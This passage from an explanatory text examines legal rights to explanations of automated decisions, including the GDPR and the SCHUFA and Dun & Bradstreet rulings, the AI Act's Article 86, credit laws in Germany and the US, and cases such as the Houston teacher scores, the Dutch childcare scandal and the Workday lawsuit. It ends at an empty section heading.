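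In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the case could go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. Their other constitutional claims failed, partly because the law lets governments use crude but rational measures. Smith wrote that if a public agency can't treat people fairly while relying on a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy. He did not think SAS should have to give up its trade secrets.

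The district settled that October. It agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who can't independently test or challenge them, according to a union press release republished by Ravitch (2017). The AFT, the national teachers' union, reports that the district also had to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

Secrecy was again the main obstacle, and the district made it worse by failing to check anything. The scores were also somewhat complex, because each one depended on the data behind all the others. An explanation might have shown a teacher that one class's results had pulled her score down, but not whether SAS had used the right data or calculated the score correctly, since an explanation can be faithful to a miscalculated score. To find the error, she would have needed the data and a way to redo the calculation.

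Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the samples couldn't be retested. The controllers had learned about the laboratory's general methods and been able to question its director, but the appeals court ruled that this was not enough.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families* reports that from 2013 the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to give childcare benefit claimants a risk score from 0 to 1. The score was meant to reflect the probability that a claim was incorrect or fraudulent. Even the officials who handled the flagged files did not understand the criteria.

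In 2014, the authority asked Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband to prove that they had spent their benefit on childcare. They sent their records. The authority asked for more documents without saying which ones, then stopped the payments and demanded thousands of euros back.

The scandal harmed tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). The tax authority penalised people on suspicion of fraud alone. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty International's finding that the model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave foreign nationals higher risk scores. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

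The model learned from data and its workings were hidden, so both complexity and secrecy played a part, but the lack of proper human review did more damage. Amnesty International criticised the authority for trusting the algorithm without proper oversight, and said the authority had an incentive to recover as much money as possible whether or not the accusations were true. Amnesty's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The dates support this, since Chermaine Leysner, a mother interviewed by Politico, received her first repayment demand in 2012, the year before the scoring began by Eychenne's account.

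If officials had seen an explanation of each score, they might have noticed that foreign nationality kept raising the scores. A list of the model's inputs would also have shown that it used citizenship. Explanations would have been more useful if the model had relied on a proxy, such as a postcode correlated with ethnicity. However, no explanation of the score would have shown the Jansens which document was missing. Officials could have told them that without knowing anything about the model.

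### Who rejected the job applicants?

A pending American lawsuit could decide how far a software company is responsible for decisions its customers make. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminates by race, age and disability. One of Workday's tools compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and gives the employer a rating such as "strong" or "low". Workday argues that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out, and that employers can switch off its AI features.

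Judge Rita Lin let the discrimination case over Workday's AI hiring tool go ahead in 2024. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court was willing to treat Workday as the employers' agent because they had plausibly delegated to it the advancing and rejecting of candidates. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim.

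On 22 June 2026, she refused to dismiss most of the claims the plaintiffs had recently added. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), one of these is that the software can reject people because of signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology looks only at qualifications. The lawsuit was still pending in August, when The Baltimore Sun published *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026).

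In this case, applicants may not even know whether a model scored them. HR Dive reports that the judge allowed Workday to give an outside administrator its list of employers that had turned on the AI features. The administrator would work out which applicants could join. A separate lawsuit from January 2026 is mainly about this kind of secrecy. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold AI scored applicants from zero to five without their knowledge and discarded the low-ranked ones before any human saw their applications. The National Law Review notes that they don't claim the algorithm was biased.

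An explanation of one rejection could show that the software had penalised a gap in employment, which would help the disability claim. It would help less with the age claim, which depends on whether the software disadvantages older applicants as a group. To show that, the plaintiffs need data on many applicants. In January 2026 they told the court that they were still waiting for Workday's bias audits, although in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) Lin strongly criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for the delays.

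### Is this a double standard?

The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues worry that people expect more transparency from machines than from each other. Their paper *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) reviews evidence that human decisions are often opaque too. A judge can't observe the brain processes that lead to a sentence, and the reasons she gives may not be her actual reasons. If courts accept such reasons from judges, it seems unfair to reject a model because nobody can trace its calculations.

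The Wisconsin Supreme Court had a similar worry about human judgement. It noted that judges had often relied on intuition to decide matters such as how long to supervise an offender, and hoped that tools like COMPAS would give them better information. Banning the scores would have left judges with less data and made them rely more on intuition.

People can be questioned and sanctioned for their decisions. A judge has to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the sentence if they are bad. A model can't defend its output or be penalized, but the institution that uses it can do both. Somebody must therefore answer for the model, but it doesn't follow that the model must be more transparent than a person. Questioning people also has limits. Nobody could rerun Loomis's sentencing without the COMPAS report to see if the judge would have done the same, but anyone with access to COMPAS could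 change one answer and see whether the score changed.

One model can repeat the same error many times. An applicant rejected by a prejudiced hiring manager can try another company, but if hundreds of companies use the same software, she may meet the same prejudice at all of them. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that, by Workday's account, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the period covered by the lawsuit. That total isn't limited to rejections influenced by AI, but it gives an idea of how many people a fault could affect.

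However, an error that recurs thousands of times is easier to find in the statistics, and engineers may be able to fix it everywhere at once. Scale is therefore a better argument for strictly testing and auditing widely used models than for explaining every decision.

Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of a model's decisions to resemble the reasons people give each other, such as "your income is too low for a loan of this size", and local explanations can take that form. They oppose demanding an account of the model's inner workings. Their objection doesn't count against the Houston teachers, who asked for a chance to check the evidence, as the air traffic controllers had won the right to do in 1982 in a case about laboratory tests.

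## Does the GDPR give people a right to an explanation?

The Houston teachers had to base their claim on the American constitution, which contains no rule about automated decisions. The European Union has a more specific law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. Lawyers argued for years over whether it entitles someone to an explanation of an automated decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that it does. The right covers only automated decisions with serious effects, and it remains unclear how accurate the explanation has to be.

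### What the articles require

Under the GDPR, a "controller" is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In the loan example, the bank is the controller of the data on the application form. The GDPR's binding rules are in its numbered articles. The recitals before them give the reasons for the rules. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

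Article 22 is the main rule on automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. A controller may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

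Other provisions set out what the controller then owes her:

| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | The controller collects data from her directly | Notice of the automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and expected consequences |
| Article 14(2)(g) | The controller gets her data from somebody else, such as a credit agency | The same |
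| Article 15(1)(h) | She asks the controller for access to her data, which she can do before or after a decision | The same |
| Article 22(3) | The controller relies on a contract or on her consent | At least human intervention, a chance to give her point of view, and a chance to contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | The controller makes an automated decision under any of the exceptions | The safeguards in Article 22(3), specific information, and an explanation of the decision |

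### One word in a recital

The dispute arose because the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71. Article 22(3) contains an otherwise similar list of safeguards without it.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman brought the issue to the attention of machine learning researchers in 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect. In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, they predicted, with a brief legal argument, that the law would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They suggested that an explanation should at least describe how the model's input features relate to its predictions, for example by showing which features matter most. They saw that this would be difficult for neural networks and presented the difficulty as an opportunity for research.

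In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi published *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one particular decision, much as researchers distinguish global from local explanations. A bank could give the general kind by telling every applicant that it considers income, debts and payment history.

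Wachter and colleagues based part of their case on the history of the law. The European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation in an earlier draft, but the final version mentions the right only in the recital. They concluded that the legislators had left it out of Article 22 on purpose.

Wachter and colleagues also based their argument on timing. A controller has to provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 around the time it obtains the data, usually before it has made a decision, so it can only describe the system in general. A person can invoke Article 15 after a decision, but the article uses the same words. Because they read "envisaged" consequences as future ones, they thought that Article 15 also required only a general description. They called this a "right to be informed" and recommended changes to the law that would create a right to explanation.

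Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, arguing that information about the logic of a decision is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who receives it. At a minimum, it should let that person exercise their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. On this reading, Articles 13 to 15 already contain a right to an explanation, whether or not it is called that.

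Selbst and Powles also rejected the sharp division between explaining a system and explaining a decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a complete account of the model, together with the applicant's data, is enough to work out why she got her result. This argument is convincing for a scorecard, but a complete account of a deep network would be far too long for her to follow, so she would still need an explanation of her own prediction.

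Wachter and colleagues had the stronger argument from the legislative history, since it would be odd for legislators to take a right out of a list and still expect judges to find it there. Article 22(3) does leave room for more, because it lists what a controller must provide "at least". The argument from purpose favoured Selbst and Powles, since someone who doesn't know what a decision was based on can hardly contest it.

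### When a credit score is itself the decision

Any right that depends on Article 22 also depends on who made the decision, because the article covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Suppose a credit agency's computer gives an applicant a poor score, and a bank employee reads the score and rejects her. If the agency only supplied a number and the employee decided, then neither the agency nor the bank made such a decision.

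A woman whose loan application had failed because of her credit score asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The Court of Justice rejected the defence in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which another company "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The Court of Justice also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant would be unable to demand the logic behind the score from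 the agency, and the bank generally would not know it.

If a bank relies heavily on a score, the ruling requires the company that produced the score to explain it. This helps a European applicant when the bank and the company each refer her to the other. The Court did not define how heavy the reliance must be, so a lender that treats the score as one consideration among several may still fall outside Article 22. The Dutch childcare scandal showed that human involvement can mean very little, so national courts have to look at what a bank's employees actually do with the scores.

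### A phone contract for €10 a month

A case about a mobile phone contract decided the dispute about explanations. An Austrian operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least to justify adequately why it could not. That ruling was final, but no one had specified what information the company had to provide. The administrative court in Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

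The Vienna court had its own ideas about this. According to cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm, but must explain*, a Swiss legal commentary, it thought the customer should get at least:

- the data that the company had used to build each factor in the score
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to the customer for each factor
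- the intervals within which different data received the same value (a company might, for example, treat everyone aged 25 to 34 alike)

It also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated for other people by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's own.

With all this information, the customer could have recalculated the score and seen whether the company had applied its rule consistently. The Houston teachers had wanted something similar.

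The Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. It required less than the Vienna court had in mind but more than a general description. A controller must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her personal data it used and how. According to cdbf.ch, the Court called this a genuine right to an explanation of how the decision-making mechanism works.

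The Court found this right in Article 15(1)(h), the provision on access to data. It interpreted the article partly by its purpose, which is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3), much as Selbst and Powles had argued. Because the ruling rests on the words "meaningful information" in Article 15, it avoids the strongest opposing argument, that legislators deliberately kept an explanation out of Article 22. The ruling also contradicts the argument that Article 15 requires only forward-looking information, because a company has to explain how it used a particular customer's data to reach a particular result.

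The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the underlying dispute, so the Vienna court had to apply the ruling to Dun & Bradstreet. Other national courts must follow the same interpretation when they face a similar issue.

### Too little information, and too much

The Court ruled that simply communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. According to cdbf.ch, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the process would be enough. The controller has to find a simple way to convey the rationale for the decision or the criteria behind it.

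The bank in the loan example therefore has to tell the applicant something short enough to understand but specific to her case. Printing the 1,061,000 weights of its network would not satisfy the law. Telling her only that it considers income, debts and payment history would not be enough either, because she still wouldn't know how it had used her data.

The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The phone customer might learn, for instance, that the assessment would have been favourable without one unpaid bill. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use the term. cdbf.ch describes it as a good method and refers readers to *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, a 2018 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell. Wachter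 and Mittelstadt, two of the three scholars who had denied that the right existed, helped to develop the kind of explanation that the Court later suggested.

The suggestion does not oblige companies to use counterfactuals, and a counterfactual may not be enough on its own. "Without the unpaid bill, you would have passed" identifies one fact that made a difference, but not the other data the company used, which the Court also requires it to disclose. The bill might not be the customer's, and she can find that out only if the company tells her which record it relied on.

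It is harder to say how faithful the explanation must be. The phrase "actually applied" rules out an invented rationale, but the Court set no test for how much error it would tolerate. A lender that uses a scorecard can comply easily, because the scorecard is the procedure, while one that uses a deep network will probably rely on a post-hoc explanation, which may be only approximately right. If a feature attribution lists income as the main reason when the network relied mostly on the applicant's postcode, the lender has not described the principles it applied, however clear the wording is, and the applicant has no easy way to discover this.

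### Who gets to see a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet's case also raised the problem that a company may say it can't explain its score without revealing a trade secret or other people's data. Loomis had lost in Wisconsin because of the same problem.

The Court of Justice ruled that the company must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A country may not have a law that denies access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

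Someone independent of the company can examine the disputed information, whereas in Houston even the school district never saw SAS's method. This helps the applicant, although she may never see the information herself and has to trust that the authority understands it.

The procedure also takes more persistence than most people would give a small dispute. In a case about a €10 contract, the phone customer had to obtain a final judgment, start a separate case to enforce it and wait for an answer from the EU's highest court.

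### The fine against Uber

National data protection authorities can investigate complaints and impose fines, so individuals do not have to enforce the GDPR alone. The Dutch authority has fined Uber €824,990,000, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these national authorities together, published this summary of the decision on 8 October 2026.

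The case began in France, where 171 Uber drivers complained to the French authority through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. It then moved to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The complaints concerned events between 2018 and 2022, when Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts if they detected possible fraud or if customers' reviews were too low. If the reviews stayed low, the systems closed the account permanently. Drivers could earn nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

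The authority found two violations:

- **Automated decisions (Article 22).** Uber suspended and closed accounts by fully automated means, which the GDPR prohibits unless one of the exceptions applies.
- **Information (Article 13).** Uber did not tell drivers enough about the automated decision-making.

The EDPB gives a single sum for both violations, so we can't tell how much of the fine was for each. Uber has stopped both practices but has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision.

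Neither violation was a refusal to explain a particular suspension afterwards, which Article 15 would have covered. Even if Uber had sent every driver a perfect explanation, the authority would still have objected to the fully automated decisions. If a driver had lost her income because software had wrongly flagged her for fraud, a person who could review the evidence and reactivate her account would have helped her more than an explanation. The case is therefore evidence that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions can have serious consequences for a company, but we can learn little from it about whether people get good explanations.

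### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

While the Uber case was under way, the European Commission proposed loosening the rule that Uber had broken. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. On 20 November 2025, the Commission sent the package to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission said it did not intend to weaken existing protections.

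The Commission's wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), replaced the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of conditions under which a controller may make one. This change may matter less than it seems, because in the SCHUFA case the Court of Justice had already treated Article 22 as a general prohibition with exceptions.

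The other change concerned the exception for contracts, which applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". On a strict reading, a lender never needs to leave the decision to a computer, because a loan officer could assess the application. The Commission wanted the exception to apply whether or not a human could have made the decision. Far more lenders could then have automated their refusals without asking for consent, and a company in Uber's position might have found it easier to defend automatic suspensions as necessary for its contracts with drivers.

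The Commission did not propose changing the safeguards in Article 22(3), so people could still have demanded human intervention and contested the result. It did not propose removing Article 15(1)(h) either. The amendment would have let companies automate more decisions, and each would have carried the right to an explanation that the Court had just recognised.

Another part of the package could have done more harm to that right, which depends on a request for access. The Commission proposed to let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A rejected applicant usually wants an explanation in order to get the loan or sue the lender, and a company could have tried to present either aim as abuse. In February 2026 the Council's presidency, the government that chairs its negotiations, narrowed this ground to cases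 where the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still opposed it in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). It wanted the law to make clear that people need not justify a request and may use one to check whether a company is acting lawfully. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised text from May, lists a request intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure" as one example of abuse. That wording could cause trouble for applicants who ask for an explanation while they are suing.

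The February text also deleted the amendment to Article 22 and the accompanying recital, a change EDRi welcomed. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) cited this as one sign that policymakers were listening to their critics, but still called for them to reject the whole package.

A milder version of the amendment soon followed. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note dated 17 April, says that several governments had asked for a compromise on Article 22. The new version kept the existing right and its limited exceptions, but a recital again stated that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. The May text also restored the existing wording that a person "shall have the right not to be subject to" such a decision, and kept the safeguards of human intervention and contestation. Its recital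 states that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also have made. If this version becomes law, judges may again have to decide how much weight to give a recital.

The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Tomas Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), published on the German news site netzpolitik.org. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the position's provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so the position's wording on that article may have changed since May.

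Parliament has yet to agree on a position. The privacy group noyb analysed over 1,000 of its members' amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules for its *Ranking*. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can it start negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission, and Article 22 applies as it stands until they adopt one.

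## What do other laws require a decision-maker to explain?

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, so a bank may avoid it by having a loan officer take a real part in each decision. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, includes a right to an explanation even when a person makes the final decision. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing. A German statute sets out what companies must disclose about their scores. In the United States, lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether or not they used a computer.

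| Law | What triggers the duty | What the person gets | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with serious effects, based on the output of a high-risk AI system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 or later in practice |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
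| German Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), section 37a | A score that predicts a person's behaviour or ability to pay | The data, the criteria and their weighting, what the score means, and a human decision | 20 November 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A refusal of credit, or another decision against the applicant | The specific main reasons | The 1970s |

### What Article 86 promises

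Annex III of the AI Act lists AI systems that legislators consider high-risk, including those used for credit scoring, recruitment, education and access to public benefits. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a person a right to an explanation if an organisation makes a decision about her "on the basis of the output" of such a system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks, are exempt.

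She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". If a loan officer weighs the score of 0.794 against the rest of the file and refuses the loan, the GDPR may not apply, but Article 86 could. The explanation would also have to cover more than the model, because the officer's own reasons may be among the main elements of the decision.

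The duty falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. In the loan example this is the bank, even if it bought the model from a software company.

### Why Article 86 probably has no effect yet

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment postponing many of the rules on high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay largely to late technical standards and a lack of guidance.

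*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. It doesn't change Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But Section 1 contains Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk. Until that rule applies, a bank can argue that no credit scoring system is legally high-risk, and that nobody can yet demand an explanation under Article 86.

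An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. She could add that the legislators were changing the dates of other provisions and would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

However, the amended Article 111(2) supports the bank. When a high-risk system enters the market or goes into service before the postponed rules apply, the regulation binds its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. This covers every credit scoring system in use today. Read literally, the provision means that no bank owes anyone an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027.

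The same provision could limit the right for much longer. A bank that installs a scoring system in 2027 and doesn't change its design might never have to explain its decisions under Article 86. Much could depend on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems stay the same. A court might also read the exemption more narrowly, because the recital that explains it is mostly about the obligations of providers, the companies that supply the systems.

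The bank's reading also makes practical sense. Providers of high-risk systems will have to give deployers instructions for interpreting the outputs, but this duty has been postponed. If Article 86 already had full effect, the bank would have to explain a system before the supplier had to help it understand the outputs.

### A lower threshold for loans

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers most consumer loans, but not mortgages or loans above €100,000. Member states had to pass laws implementing it by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to a summary by the Austrian Parliament.

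Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for human intervention if the lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data. She can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

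Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that this threshold is much lower than the GDPR's because automated processing only has to be "involved". The applicant doesn't have to prove that the loan officer merely approved whatever the computer recommended or that the bank relied heavily on an outside score.

What the explanation must contain is less certain. Górski notes that "logic" could mean anything from the bare fact that the bank used AI to a full set of mathematical formulas. It could also mean how the model treats applicants in general or how it treated this one. Courts in Amsterdam and Austria had required only the general weights before the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the GDPR's similar wording in 2025. That ruling favours an explanation of the individual result.

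The directive also affects Article 86, which applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere. Górski concludes that Article 86 therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring, and cites a 2025 article by the legal scholar Žiga Škorjanc on how the laws interact.

This is convincing for an ordinary consumer loan, where the two rights largely overlap. But the phrase "to the extent that" suggests that Article 86 could still apply where other laws provide no such right. For example, a mortgage applicant falls outside the directive, and the GDPR may not help her if a loan officer made the decision. Article 86 may matter most outside lending, such as when a recruiter rejects a candidate partly because of a score, since no rule like Article 18(8) covers that candidate.

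### What German scoring companies must disclose

On 17 April 2026, Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed an act that implemented the directive and added section 37a to the country's data protection law. The law firm Heuking (2026) traces the plan for this section to the SCHUFA ruling, which brought many credit scores under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Section 37a creates an exception that allows such scores under certain conditions.

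The conditions appear in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). Companies may not calculate these scores from:

- sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin
- age, sex or name
- data from social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- addresses

They must also be able to show, by a recognised statistical method, that the remaining data are relevant to the prediction. A credit agency may count an unpaid debt only in certain cases, such as when a court has confirmed it, the debtor has acknowledged it, or the debtor has received at least two written reminders and a warning without disputing it.

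These rules help some applicants more than an explanation would. If a lender can't use postcodes in the score, applicants don't have to find out that theirs was used and then argue that this was unfair. The rules could also keep some of the most advanced models out of German lending. The CADENCE models, for example, learned from banking events, and a score that used a customer's account payments as inputs would break the rules.

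On request, the company that calculates a score must tell the person:

1. which of her data and which criteria it used
2. how it weighted the categories of criteria, and the individual criteria that most influenced the score
3. how much her particular score means
4. which scores it has calculated and who received them

The second item comes close to requiring a feature attribution, and a company that uses a deep network would need a post-hoc method to produce one. The statute doesn't require a counterfactual, so the applicant may learn that her missed payments mattered most without learning how many fewer would have changed the decision.

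The company must keep this information for a year. The person can also contest a decision based on the score, give her point of view and have a human decide.

The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) estimates that section 37a affects about a dozen companies and will cost them a total of €346,000 a year, plus a one-time €131,000. Businesses reported that they already answered such requests. They saw only the storage rule as a major change, since some had deleted the data much sooner. These figures suggest that explaining credit scores can be cheap, at least with the scoring methods these companies use now. The estimate assumes that the number of requests won't rise.

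Bitkom (2026), which represents Germany's digital industry, objected to a draft that banned address data without exception and said the draft failed to create legal certainty. In the committee, the opposition party AfD argued that lenders could still use the banned data with an applicant's consent, and that applicants would agree to get better terms. If so, the people who most need a loan would get the least protection from the ban.

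According to the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), Germany's official law gazette, the same act requires lenders to tell applicants without delay if they decide not to lend. An applicant has to know she was refused before she can ask why.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and the duty to give reasons makes discrimination harder to hide. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them.

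The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones. A lender can't just say the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also says the lender must name a factor that counted against her even if its connection with credit risk isn't obvious. But the lender doesn't have to explain how the factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without saying she has lived at her address for too short a time.

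The commentary suggests that a lender using a scorecard can choose which reasons to give by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people averaged 35 points for employment and −5 for payment record, while the applicant got 30 and −60. The applicant fell short by 5 points on employment and 55 on payment record, so payment record is the main reason. This is a simple form of feature attribution, and American lenders used it long before researchers developed LIME.

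A deep network doesn't give separate points for each factor, so the lender can't do this calculation directly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from doing so. The agency also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. A lender would have to check that the approximation was accurate, which might be impossible for some models.

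A second circular, from 2023, covered the bureau's sample form, which lists common reasons for refusal. Lenders could not tick the closest item if it didn't reflect the real reason. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The act and Regulation B remained in force, so lenders still have to give specific reasons, and applicants can still sue them if they don't. But applicants can no longer cite current guidance that a lender must validate its post-hoc explanations or give up the model. In November 2025 the bureau proposed changes to Regulation B, but these concerned discrimination, not the duty to give reasons.

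The American duty is easier to trigger than the European ones because it applies to a refusal regardless of the technology used. But it gives the applicant less, since Regulation B provides no general right to have a person review the decision.

Colorado has gone further than federal law. A 2024 state act covered important decisions in areas such as lending, employment, housing and health care. As originally passed, it required organisations to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision and to say how an AI system contributed. It also gave people the right to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature delayed the act's start from February to June 2026. Its successor, SB 26-189, is due to apply from January 2027.

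### Which methods suit the AI Act?

An organisation that is legally required to explain a black-box model's decisions has to choose an explanation method. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks ten common methods by how well they meet the act's requirements.

A legal expert on the team first translated Article 86 into technical properties. On this reading, an explanation should be faithful, robust and brief. A faithful explanation names the features that influenced the output and no others. A robust explanation is hard to manipulate and stays similar for similar cases.

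The researchers then rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers revised them after checking the literature. They converted the ratings to a scale with a maximum of 1 and averaged the three categories:

overall score = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) / 3

The table gives the results for five methods. The figures for DiCE and LIME follow from the study's ratings and formula.

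| Method | Form of explanation | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature attribution | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | Short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Set of rules | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | Feature attribution | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first, while LIME scores poorly because its explanations can change from one run to the next. But SHAP's perfect rating for faithfulness applies to exact calculations, and Sovrano and colleagues note that the faster approximations can be less faithful.

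The ranking also depends on how much each category counts. The order stayed the same when the researchers varied the legal weights of the individual properties by up to 0.2, but they always gave the three categories equal weight. If brevity counted twice as much as each of the other two, Anchors would score 0.76 and SHAP 0.75. A judge who cared most about whether applicants could understand their explanations might reasonably prefer Anchors.

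Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. One reason is that all ten methods explain only a model's output. Article 86 also covers the main elements of the decision, such as the bank's cut-off or the loan officer's doubts about a business plan, and the bank has to get those from its staff.

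## How is a single prediction explained?

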